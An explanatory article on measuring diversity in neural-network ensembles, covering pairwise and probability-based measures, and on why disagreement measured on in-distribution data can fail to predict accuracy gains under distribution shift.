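# Why ensemble diversity measured on in-distribution data can fail to predict gains in out-of-distribution accuracy

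## What an ensemble is and why its members' disagreement is measured

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models that all receive the same input. Each model, or member, makes its own prediction, and a simple rule combines the predictions into one. Ensembles of neural networks usually classify more accurately than their individual members, and the standard explanation is that the members make different mistakes. Researchers therefore measure how much the members' predictions differ, which they call diversity, and many take a high value as a good sign. They mostly measure diversity on data that resemble the training data, but they often want the ensemble to be accurate on data that differ from the training data. Inferring that accuracy from the measured diversity requires a further argument.

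### From one network to several

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class, with the probabilities summing to one. With three classes, the output might be cat 0.7, dog 0.2, deer 0.1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the predicted class matches the true label.

Suppose there are M members, and write f₁(x), …, f_M(x) for their outputs on an input x. The usual way to combine them is to average the probabilities class by class:

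f̄(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)] / M

The ensemble then predicts the class with the highest average probability. A majority vote counts each member's predicted class once and ignores how confident the member was. The two rules can give different answers. If one member outputs cat 0.9, dog 0.1, and two others output cat 0.4, dog 0.6, the average favours cat (0.57), but dog wins the vote two to one. Another variant averages the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) use it alongside voting in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that averaging probabilities is far more common in the literature.

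Most of the evidence concerns one design, the deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the recipe that later work follows. It trains several networks, five by default, with the same architecture on the whole training set and averages their predicted probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. These differences are enough to produce distinct members because training a neural network can end in many different solutions, and the starting weights and data order affect which one it reaches.

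Bagging, a technique older than deep ensembles, gives each member its own random resample of the training data to make the members differ. But a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. They were less concerned with accuracy than with reliable uncertainty estimates, and wanted the averaged probabilities to show low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Other researchers mix architectures within one ensemble. Abe and colleagues call these ensembles heterogeneous, to distinguish them from homogeneous deep ensembles, whose members share an architecture.

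### Why different errors help

An ensemble of five identical networks is no more accurate than one of them. Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* states the classic condition for an ensemble to beat its members, which is that they must be accurate and diverse. Accurate members do better than random guessing on new inputs. Diverse members make different errors on new inputs, so when one is wrong, the others can correct it.

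Suppose three ensemble members choose between two classes by majority vote, and each is wrong on 20% of inputs, independently of the others. The vote is wrong only when at least two members are wrong at once, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so voting roughly halves the error rate. Adding members can reduce it much further. Dietterich gives the example of 21 independent classifiers, each wrong 30% of the time, whose majority is wrong only about 2.6% of the time. But voting increases the error rate when members are wrong more often than right. For example, three independent members with 60% error produce a vote with about 65% error.

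These calculations depend entirely on the members making errors independently, which training networks separately does not guarantee. Some pictures are hard for any network, and members with the same architecture and training data are likely to get the same ones wrong. Safety engineers encountered this problem long before deep learning. Rosales and colleagues cite the finding that programs written by separate teams to the same specification still do not fail independently.

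Researchers measure disagreement to see how the members actually behave. The simplest of many measures is the disagreement rate, which is the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes, averaged over all pairs. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026). It is easy to compute because it requires no labels, but for the same reason it doesn't show which member, if any, is right.

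### Better than what?

Reports that an ensemble helps may use different baselines. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) splits an ensemble's loss (a penalty for assigning probability to wrong answers) into the average loss of its members minus a diversity term. That makes the average member the natural baseline, and "ensemble gain" without further qualification means the ensemble's accuracy minus its members' average accuracy. Rosales and colleagues instead subtract the accuracy of the best member, because they reason that an ensemble only makes sense if it beats its strongest network. Someone deploying a system may care only about the ensemble's own accuracy.

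Two invented ensembles of three members show how far these can diverge.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the members | 66%, 72%, 81% | 82%, 83%, 84% |
| Accuracy of the ensemble | 79% | 85% |
| Gain over the average member | +6 points | +2 points |
| Gain over the best member | −2 points | +1 point |

Ensemble A's gain over its average member is three times B's, but A is less accurate than B. One of A's three networks is also more accurate alone than the full ensemble.

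### Data like the training data, and data unlike it

A distribution here is the source of examples, which determines which inputs appear, how often, and with which labels. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) calls the distribution that supplies the training data in-distribution (ID), and measures ID accuracy on held-out examples from it. Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). ID accuracy estimates how well a model will do on new examples from the same distribution, but doesn't guarantee accuracy on OOD data. Many applications need both. The paper's examples are a kitchen robot, which has to work in other people's homes, and software that reads satellite images, which should still work next year.

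OOD covers a lot of ground, and two sorts of change matter for ensembles.

In an input shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, the robot that learnt to recognise mugs in one kitchen may have to recognise them in another, where the lamps and counters are different but the same objects count as mugs. Many papers call this covariate shift. Others use the term diversity shift, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes as a generalisation of covariate shift in which the test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, while the process that generates the data is unchanged. "Diversity" here refers to the data, not to disagreement between ensemble members.

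In a correlation shift, a feature that predicted the label in training stops predicting it. Such a feature is a shortcut. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well in training by detecting grass, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial recognition service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow on an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

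In both examples, the right answer for a given picture stays the same, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. A correlation shift changes how much a part of the picture reveals about the answer. To make this precise, *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers only features that do not determine the label, such as background, and sorts their values into two sets.

- Values that occur in only one of the two datasets produce diversity shift. Its size is half the total difference in probability over those values.
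- Values that occur in both datasets, but with different label probabilities, produce correlation shift. Its size is half the sum of those differences, with more weight on values that are common in both.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and a real dataset can score above 0 on both. If the training data contained no beaches, the cow on the beach is a new kind of input and also breaks a correlation.

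### The recurring test sets

Most experiments on ensembles under distribution shift use the image collections CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers train on one of these collections, treat its standard test images as ID data, and then test on shifted variants with the same classes.

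*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) introduced CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new pictures collected by repeating the original CIFAR-10 process. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did the same for ImageNet with ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 new photographs from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) added 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, shrunk to CIFAR size, to the CIFAR-10 images. The added pictures can be used to test a CIFAR-10 network on familiar classes from an unfamiliar source. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) created CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of artificial corruption,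 including noise, blur, snow and fog, to the original test pictures at five levels of severity.

Papers differ on which of these count as OOD. Abe and colleagues count all five variants as OOD. Rosales and colleagues count ImageNetV2 as ID, because its images and labels have a similar distribution to the training set's, and call only corrupted images OOD. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* uses three categories, with "distribution-shifted" data separate from OOD data.

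ImageNetV2 seems better described as OOD than ID, although its makers tried hard to match the original and described the shift in their earlier CIFAR-10 set as "minute". If the new images came from the same distribution, accuracy should match the old figure to within about a percentage point of sampling error, but Recht and colleagues saw ImageNet models lose 11 to 14 points. They thought it unlikely that years of tuning on the old test set had inflated the old scores, because the ranking of the models hardly changed. Ye and colleagues also estimate a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Papers can classify the same test set differently, so it is safest to check which one a claim about "ID diversity" rests on.

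### From disagreement on ID data to accuracy on OOD data

Ensemble members are commonly expected to disagree more when the data shift. Training pushes every member towards the same labels on the same examples, so the members have little room to differ near those examples. Further away, the training data don't constrain them to agree, so their predictions should drift apart. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes this intuition and notes that its supporters tend to demonstrate it on low-dimensional toy problems. Combined with the older idea that members with different errors correct one another, this intuition suggests that diversity should be useful when the data change.

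Now consider someone who must choose between several candidate ensembles before the shift arrives. They have ID data and no OOD data, so they measure disagreement on the ID data and pick the ensemble with the most. The choice rests on three steps:

1. Ensembles whose members disagree more on ID data also have members that disagree more on OOD data.
2. More disagreement on OOD data produces a larger ensemble gain there.
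3. A larger ensemble gain on OOD data means higher OOD accuracy.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

People commonly expect an ensemble's members to disagree more on out-of-distribution (OOD) data than on in-distribution (ID) data. Even if this holds for every ensemble, ranking ensembles by disagreement could give a different order on OOD data than on ID data. Suppose the disagreement rate rises from 5% on ID data to 20% on OOD data in one ensemble, and from 8% to 15% in another. Disagreement rises in both, but the first ensemble is less diverse than the second on ID data and more diverse on OOD data.

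Disagreement on OOD data also does not have to improve accuracy. If one member classifies a picture of a truck as a ship and another classifies it as an airplane, they disagree, but averaging their predictions will seldom give the right answer. Averaging can even replace a right answer with a wrong one. If one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 and the other gives it 0.05, the first member is right, but the average is only 0.30, and the ensemble will be wrong if another class averages higher.

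When the members of two ensembles differ in accuracy, as those of A and B do in the table above, the ensemble with the larger gain is not necessarily more accurate. Gain is the improvement over an ensemble's own members, and weaker members leave more room for improvement.

An experiment that measures both disagreement and gain on the same OOD test set therefore tests only whether OOD disagreement correlates with OOD gain. It does not show whether the gain could have been predicted from ID data, or whether the ensemble with the larger gain was the better choice.

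## How disagreement between networks is measured

So far, disagreement has meant the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes. Researchers measure diversity in many other ways, so two papers that report it may have measured quite different things. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten measures in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* and noted that the field had no strict definition of diversity.

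The measures differ mainly in whether they compare predicted classes, right and wrong answers, probabilities, or what happens inside the networks. Some require true labels, which OOD data often lack.

Suppose ensemble members F and G classify ten pictures of cats, dogs and deer. F gets seven right and G gets six.

| Picture | True class | F predicts | G predicts | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
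| 1 | cat | cat | cat | both |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | both |
| 3 | dog | dog | dog | both |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | both |
| 5 | deer | deer | deer | both |
| 6 | cat | cat | dog | F |
| 7 | deer | deer | dog | F |
| 8 | dog | cat | dog | G |
| 9 | deer | cat | dog | neither |
| 10 | cat | dog | dog | neither |

### Predicted classes

F and G predict different classes for pictures 6 to 9, so their disagreement rate is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The rate can range from 0 to 1.

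Inaccurate networks have more opportunity to disagree, because there are many ways to be wrong. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tried to correct for this when they compared a baseline network with a series of other networks. They divided each disagreement rate by the other network's error rate:

normalised disagreement = disagreement rate / (1 − accuracy)

The score is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 with F as the baseline and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 with G as the baseline, so the same pair has two scores. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For two equally accurate networks, the normalised score therefore lies between 0 and 2. Dividing by the error rate doesn't completely remove the influence of accuracy. Fort and colleagues also plotted the score against accuracy, with curves for the lowest and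 highest diversity they would expect at each accuracy.

### Right and wrong answers

Many older measures ignore which class a member predicted and record only whether it was right. For two members, all the information then fits in a two-by-two table:

| | G right | G wrong |
|---|---|---|
| F right | N₁₁ = 5 | N₁₀ = 2 |
| F wrong | N₀₁ = 1 | N₀₀ = 2 |

Researchers combine these four counts in several ways, all of which require labels. N is the total number of inputs.

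| Measure | Formula | Range | More diverse when | F and G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness disagreement | (N₁₀ + N₀₁) / N | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.30 |
| Double fault | N₀₀ / N | 0 to 1 | lower | 0.20 |
| Q statistic | (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁) | −1 to 1 | lower | 0.67 |
| Error correlation ρ | (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / √[(N₁₁+N₁₀)(N₀₁+N₀₀)(N₁₁+N₀₁)(N₁₀+N₀₀)] | −1 to 1 | lower | 0.36 |
| Ratio-error | (N₁₀ + N₀₁) / N₀₀ | 0 upwards | higher | 1.5 |
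| Jaccard similarity of errors | N₀₀ / (N₁₀ + N₀₁ + N₀₀) | 0 to 1 | lower | 0.40 |

Correctness disagreement is the share of inputs on which exactly one member is right. Kuncheva and Whitaker call it the disagreement measure, and *Multi-Symmetry Ensembles* (2023) calls it error inconsistency. It is easy to confuse with the disagreement rate, which also counts inputs on which both members are wrong but give different answers. In picture 9, F calls the deer a cat and G calls it a dog, so the picture counts toward the disagreement rate but not toward correctness disagreement. This is why the disagreement rate is 0.4 and correctness disagreement is 0.3. With only two classes, the two measures would be equal, because two wrong members would have to give the same answer.

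Q and ρ are both expected to be 0 for independent members and are positive when the members fail together more often than independent members would. *Model Ratatouille* (2022) reports 1 − Q, so that a higher number means more diversity, and checks its results with the ratio-error, which it credits to a 2003 paper by Matti Aksela. A drawback of Q is that it equals 1 when G gets wrong every input that F gets wrong, because N₀₁ is then 0, even if G makes many further errors of its own.

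*Exploring new ways* (2023) uses Cohen's kappa, which also accounts for chance. If F and G erred independently, they would both be right on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of inputs and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so their results would match on 54%. They actually match on 70%. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35. A value of 1 means the two always succeed and fail together, and 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance.

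None of these formulas distinguishes picture 9, where F and G give different wrong answers, from picture 10, where they give the same wrong answer. This difference matters in a larger ensemble. If two of five members are right, the right answer gets the most votes when the other three each give a different wrong answer, but loses when all three give the same one. Aksela (2007), in *Adaptive combinations of classifiers with application to on-line handwritten character recognition*, therefore argued that members should agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. His same-fault measure is the share of inputs on which both members give the same wrong answer, which is 0.1 for F and G. *Exploring new ways* proposes a related ratio, the number of shared errors with different answers divided by the number with identical answers, which is 1 / 1 = 1 for F and G.

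Member accuracy also affects most of these numbers. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), an audit of diversity measures for ensembles of language models, examines how the two-by-two measures depend on one another and on accuracy. For any pair,

correctness disagreement = 2 × (average error rate − double fault)

For F and G, this gives 2 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.30. Ranking pairs by correctness disagreement is therefore the same as ranking them by double fault when all the pairs have the same average accuracy, but the rankings can differ when average accuracy varies. The audit also includes "strict diversity", the share of inputs that at least one member gets wrong. Two identical networks with a 40% error rate would score 0.4 on this measure, although they never disagree.

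### More than two members

Researchers usually extend a pairwise measure to a larger ensemble by averaging it over all pairs. Aksela points out a drawback of using this average to choose the number of members. Adding a third member to the most diverse pair can't raise the average, so the measure favours an ensemble of two.

Other measures use all the members at once, and Kuncheva and Whitaker studied six of these. Below, l is the number of members, out of M, that are right on a given input.

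- The entropy measure averages min(l, M − l) over the inputs and divides by its largest possible value, M/2 rounded down. It runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the members split evenly between right and wrong. Despite the name, it involves no logarithm.
- Kohavi-Wolpert variance averages l(M − l) / M² and lies between 0 and 0.25. Kuncheva and Whitaker proved that it equals the average correctness disagreement times (M − 1) / 2M, so for ensembles of one size the two give the same ranking.
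- Interrater agreement equals 1 − (average correctness disagreement) / [2p̄(1 − p̄)], where p̄ is the members' average accuracy. It is 1 for members that always succeed and fail together, and lower values mean more diversity.
- Difficulty is the variance of l / M across inputs, from 0 to 0.25. It is high when all members find the same inputs easy and the same inputs hard, so a low value indicates diversity.
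- Generalised diversity is 1 − p(2) / p(1). Here p(1) is the probability that a randomly chosen member fails on a random input, and p(2) is the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Coincident failure diversity considers only inputs on which at least one member fails. It averages (M − i) / (M − 1) over them, where i is the number of members that fail. It is 1 if no two members ever fail on the same input and 0 if all members always fail together.

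### How well the measures tracked majority-vote accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker compared these six measures with four pairwise ones: correctness disagreement, double fault, Q and error correlation. They used rank correlations, which compare orderings and run from −1 to 1, to examine how closely the ten measures agreed with one another and how well they tracked the benefit of majority voting.

The first experiment used artificial patterns of right and wrong answers for ensembles of three, five and nine members. Within each ensemble, all members had about the same accuracy and every pair had about the same Q. The ensembles were spread evenly over the range of Q. On these ensembles, any two diversity measures had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 in absolute value, and each measure had a correlation of about 0.94 or more with the vote's improvement over the best member.

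Next, they listed all 563 ways in which three members could each get exactly 18 of 30 inputs right. The measures still agreed closely with one another, but their correlation with majority-vote accuracy fell to about 0.5 for nine of them and 0.74 for coincident failure diversity. One of the 563 ensembles shows how a diverse ensemble can fail. Its members' errors were slightly negatively correlated, and no input was missed by all three. But on 13 of the 30 inputs, two members were wrong and outvoted the third. The majority vote was therefore right on 57% of inputs, compared with 60% for each member.

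The third experiment used real data on breast tumours. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 ensembles of three simple classifiers, giving each classifier a different subset of ten features. No measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's improvement over the best member. For double fault, ensembles with more shared errors even had slightly larger improvements, the opposite of the expected relation. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value here, but suggested that the improvements may have been too small to detect and that three members may have been too few.

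Their last experiment used nine members, produced by bagging or by choosing weak classifiers at random. Across the six settings, the average correlation between two diversity measures was between 0.56 and 0.97, but the average correlation between diversity and ensemble accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.30. Double fault had a much stronger correlation with vote accuracy in one setting, −0.95 for bagged neural networks. But members that are rarely wrong are also rarely wrong together, so double fault partly measures member accuracy. Shipp and Kuncheva reached a similar conclusion after testing ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers. Only double fault and difficulty correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of any combination method. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly linked to ensemble accuracy.

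Six of the ten measures have the weakness that they don't change when "right" and "wrong" are swapped throughout. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the example of three members, two always right and one always wrong. The entropy measure is at its maximum of 1, and the majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the accurate members with another that is always wrong leaves the entropy measure at 1 but makes the vote always wrong.

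Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended the Q statistic, mainly because it is easy to calculate and interpret, but doubted that any of the measures would be of practical use in designing ensembles. Their classifiers were small by today's standards, so the exact correlations may not carry over to deep ensembles. Their real test data came from the same source as the training data, so distribution shift does not explain why diversity was a poor guide to the benefit of voting.

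### Probabilities

Two networks can predict the same class with very different confidence, so many deep learning papers compare the full set of class probabilities. The following measures require no labels and give a value for each input, which researchers then average over the test set.

Variance is the average squared distance of the members' probabilities from the ensemble's average, summed over the classes:

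Var(x) = Σ_c (1/M) Σ_i [f_i,c(x) − f̄_c(x)]²

Here f_i,c(x) is the probability that member i assigns to class c, and f̄_c(x) is the average over members. The variance is 0 when all members assign the same probabilities, and it reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/M, when each member assigns probability 1 to a different class.

Jensen-Shannon divergence uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is 0 for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely:

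JSD(x) = H(f̄(x)) − (1/M) Σ_i H(f_i(x))

The difference is large when the members are confident but contradict each other, because their average is then uncertain, and it is 0 when every member is unsure in the same way. Its maximum is log M, provided there are at least M classes. The difference is also called mutual information, because it measures how much the predicted class would reveal about which member produced it. Aksela uses the same name for the information that two members' predicted classes share across a dataset, a different quantity for which low values indicate diversity.

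Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two members' probabilities p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The KL divergence between two members' predicted class probabilities, p and q, is 0 when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping p and q changes the result, so some papers average the two directions. Another option is cosine similarity, Σ_c p_c q_c / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), which is 1 for identical predictions and 0 when the members put all their probability on different classes.

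These measures can rank inputs differently from the disagreement rate. Suppose F and G give the following probabilities for two pictures from the earlier table, and both give deer a probability of zero.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 6 |
|---|---|---|
| F | cat 0.95, dog 0.05 | cat 0.55, dog 0.45 |
| G | cat 0.55, dog 0.45 | cat 0.45, dog 0.55 |
| Same predicted class? | yes | no |
| Variance | 0.080 | 0.005 |
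| Jensen-Shannon divergence (natural log) | 0.119 | 0.005 |
| KL divergence, average of both directions | 0.549 | 0.020 |

The variance is 16 times higher for picture 1, where the members agree on the class, than for picture 6, where they don't. KL divergence is especially sensitive to small probabilities. About 80% of its value for picture 1 comes from "dog", to which F assigns a probability of only 0.05.

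### Inside the networks

Networks can also give the same output for different reasons. One might recognise a cow by its shape and another by the grass around it. On typical photographs both would answer "cow" with high confidence, and all the measures above would show almost no diversity. Comparing the networks' internal workings could, in principle, reveal the difference before they are given images of cows without grass.

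Comparing them neuron by neuron doesn't work, because two networks can store the same concept in different neurons. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing relations between inputs. Researchers run a set of inputs through a layer of each network. For each network, they make a table of how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of inputs. If K and L are the two tables, then

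CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)]

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two tables depend on each other. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more diverse representations. It applies to a set of inputs and gives no score for a single one.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch proposed comparing which pixels matter to each network (*Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*). An attribution method such as Saliency scores every pixel by its influence on the prediction. Their measure takes the variance of each pixel's score across the members and adds these variances over all pixels and colour channels. It is 0 when all members rely on the same pixels to the same degree, and has no fixed maximum. They reasoned that members that reach correct answers from independent evidence should share fewer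 failures. CKA doesn't require labels, and neither does attribution variance if the attributions explain the predicted class rather than the true one.

### Do the different measures agree?

Later papers often report that the choice of measure made little difference. Fort and colleagues reached equivalent conclusions with KL divergence and other distances between probabilities. *Model Ratatouille* found similar results with 1 − Q and the ratio-error. *LoMETab* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) varied two settings that control how much ensemble members differ, and KL divergence and the disagreement rate increased together. On one dataset, the disagreement rate rose from about 1% or less to between 14% and 17%. How these settings affected accuracy depended on the dataset.

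In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe and colleagues compared their preferred diversity measure, the Jensen gap, with others. The Jensen gap is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction. Across many CIFAR-10 ensembles, it correlated strongly with measures based on KL divergence, cosine similarity and the correlation between members' predictions. These ensembles differed in architecture, and those made of stronger networks tended to be less diverse. Some of the agreement between measures may therefore reflect differences in member accuracy, and the measures might agree less closely among ensembles of equally accurate networks.

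Highly correlated diversity measures can still differ in ways that matter when choosing an ensemble. Aksela used a range of diversity measures to choose the best four of eight classifiers for handwritten characters. Five of the measures, including Q, error correlation and correctness disagreement, gave the same four, and a vote among those classifiers was wrong on 18.6% of characters. Two measures that don't use the true labels gave a different four, with an error rate of 20.4%, which was worse than the best single classifier's 19.3%.

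Aksela's exponential error count, designed to penalise identical mistakes, gave the lowest error rate, 17.7%. For each i, the number of times exactly i members give the same wrong answer is raised to the power i. The sum of these terms is then divided by one more than the number of inputs that every member gets right. The ranking of the measures may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from a single task with eight classifiers. But it shows that different diversity measures can lead to different ensembles, and that ignoring the labels can lead to a higher error rate.

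### Unlabelled data and averages

Researchers can compute the disagreement rate, all the probability measures above, CKA and attribution variance on unlabelled OOD data. The measures from the two-by-two table require labels. So do the Jensen gap for the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability of the correct class, and Fort and colleagues' normalised score, which uses accuracy. Using ID accuracy in place of OOD accuracy in that score can be badly misleading. If a network has an error rate of 10% on ID data and 30% on OOD data, an OOD disagreement rate of 15% gives a score of 1.5 with the ID error rate but 0.5 with the OOD error rate.

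Even without labels, disagreement gives some information about accuracy. Two members' disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so their average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. For F and G, that minimum is 20%. Their actual average error rate is 35%, because the disagreement rate misses both members' errors on picture 10 and counts only one of their two errors on picture 9.

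Averaging over a test set also hides which inputs the members disagree on. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, counted how many different classes the members predicted for each picture. An ordinary ensemble of five networks that differed only in their last two layers averaged 1.05 classes per picture on ImageNet's standard test pictures, so its members disagreed on at most 5% of them.

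They also used a smoother version of this count, which adds up the highest probability that any member gives to each class, up to a constant factor. They trained an ensemble to disagree and used this score to find the pictures on which its members differed most. Some of these were ambiguous, such as a comic-style picture labelled "cowboy hat" that could also fairly be labelled "comic book". Disagreement about such a picture is weak evidence of how the members will perform on a new kind of data.

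An ID average also weights each kind of input by its share of the ID data. Suppose 2% of the ID pictures were taken at night, and two members disagree on half of those. The night pictures add only one percentage point to the pair's ID disagreement rate. If the OOD data consist entirely of similar night pictures, the pair will disagree on about 50% of them. A second pair that disagrees more often by day but hardly ever at night would rank above the first pair on ID data and below it on OOD data.

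In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues measured the variance among members' predictions on each input, using ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles. Variance tended to be higher on OOD data than on ID data. They then compared ID and OOD inputs on which the members were equally uncertain on average, measuring each member's uncertainty as 1 − Σ_c p_c², where p_c is the probability it assigns to class c. For these inputs, the expected variance on ID and OOD data differed by at most a few percentage points. The overall average was higher on OOD data mainly because the individual networks were uncertain about more of the inputs.

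## When diversity equals the gain from averaging, and when it does not

The variance of the members' probabilities equals the amount by which averaging them improves the Brier score. It is less closely tied to the improvement in log loss, which most classifiers minimise in training. No measure computed without labels can exactly determine the gain in accuracy.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. A lower score is better. Suppose two ensemble members classify a picture as either a cat or a dog. The first gives cat a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5, so the ensemble gives it 0.7.

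| | Probability of cat | Brier score if it is a cat | Brier score if it is a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Second member | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two scores | | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Improvement | | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Averaging improves the score by 0.08 whichever animal is in the picture. Each member's prediction differs from the ensemble's by 0.2 on both classes, so the variance is also 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

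To see why the two always match, write y for the label and split each member's error into its deviation from the ensemble and the ensemble's own error:

f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

‖f_i − y‖² = ‖f_i − f̄‖² + ‖f̄ − y‖² + 2(f_i − f̄)·(f̄ − y)

Averaging over the members removes the last term, because their deviations from their own average add up to zero. This leaves

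average member Brier score − ensemble Brier score = (1/M) Σ_i ‖f_i − f̄‖² = variance

The label affects both Brier scores but cancels out of the difference.

Krogh and Vedelsby derived this identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) for networks that predict a number instead of a class, and called the variance "ambiguity". *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to AI systems that forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. Abe and colleagues use the classification version in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, but their main text reverses the subtraction, giving the ensemble's score minus the members' average, which would make the variance negative. Their appendix derives it with the correct sign.

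Since the variance can't be negative, the ensemble's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores, but it can be worse than the best member's. If the picture shows a cat, the first member alone scores 0.02 and the ensemble scores 0.18.

The ensemble's Brier score can't be negative, so the variance can't exceed the members' average score. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that if the variance on a single input is high, the members' average error there must be high too, but that the error can also be high when the variance is low, because the members may agree on a wrong answer.

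### The identity applies only to the data measured

The identity holds for each input, so it also holds for the average over any test set. The variance on a test set therefore gives the Brier gain on that same set. The identity does not relate ID variance to OOD gain, so predicting one from the other requires a further assumption about how these particular networks behave on the new inputs.

Even variance may not grow away from the training data. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that networks that have all learnt nearly the same function will also agree on distant inputs, whether or not that function is correct for those inputs.

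Someone with unlabeled OOD inputs can compute the variance on them instead of relying on ID data. This variance gives the exact OOD Brier gain, but not the OOD Brier score. In the example above, the gain is 0.08 whichever label is correct, while the ensemble's score is 0.18 for one label and 0.98 for the other. Ranking ensembles by OOD variance therefore ranks them by gain, not by score.

### Log loss and the Jensen gap

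Log loss is −log of the probability that a network gives to the true class. It is a convex function of that probability, meaning that its graph curves upwards. For any such function, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the loss of an average is no greater than the average of the losses. The difference between the two is the Jensen gap. For the Brier score, it is the variance. For log loss, it is

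Jensen gap = log f̄_y − (1/M) Σ_i log f_i,y

where f_i,y is the probability that member i gives to the true class. This equals the logarithm of the ordinary mean of those probabilities divided by their geometric mean (the M-th root of their product).

The gain in log loss depends on the label because the true class appears in the formula. In the cat-or-dog example, the gain is 0.04 if the picture shows a cat and 0.29 if it shows a dog, even though the predictions and their variance are the same in both cases.

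Differences in the probabilities that members give the other classes do not affect the Jensen gap for log loss. Suppose a picture shows a cat and both members give cat a probability of 0.6, but one gives the remaining 0.4 to dog and the other gives it to deer. The variance is 0.08 again, yet the gap is zero. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe and colleagues describe the gap as zero only when all members make the same prediction. That is true of the Brier score, but for log loss the members need only give the true class the same probability.

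Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, traced the label dependence to how the ensemble combines its members' predictions. If the ensemble takes the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one, the gain in log loss is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each member's, which doesn't depend on the label. For neural networks, this is the same as averaging the raw scores. In the example, the ensemble would then give cat a probability of 0.75, and the gain would be 0.11 whichever animal is the correct label.

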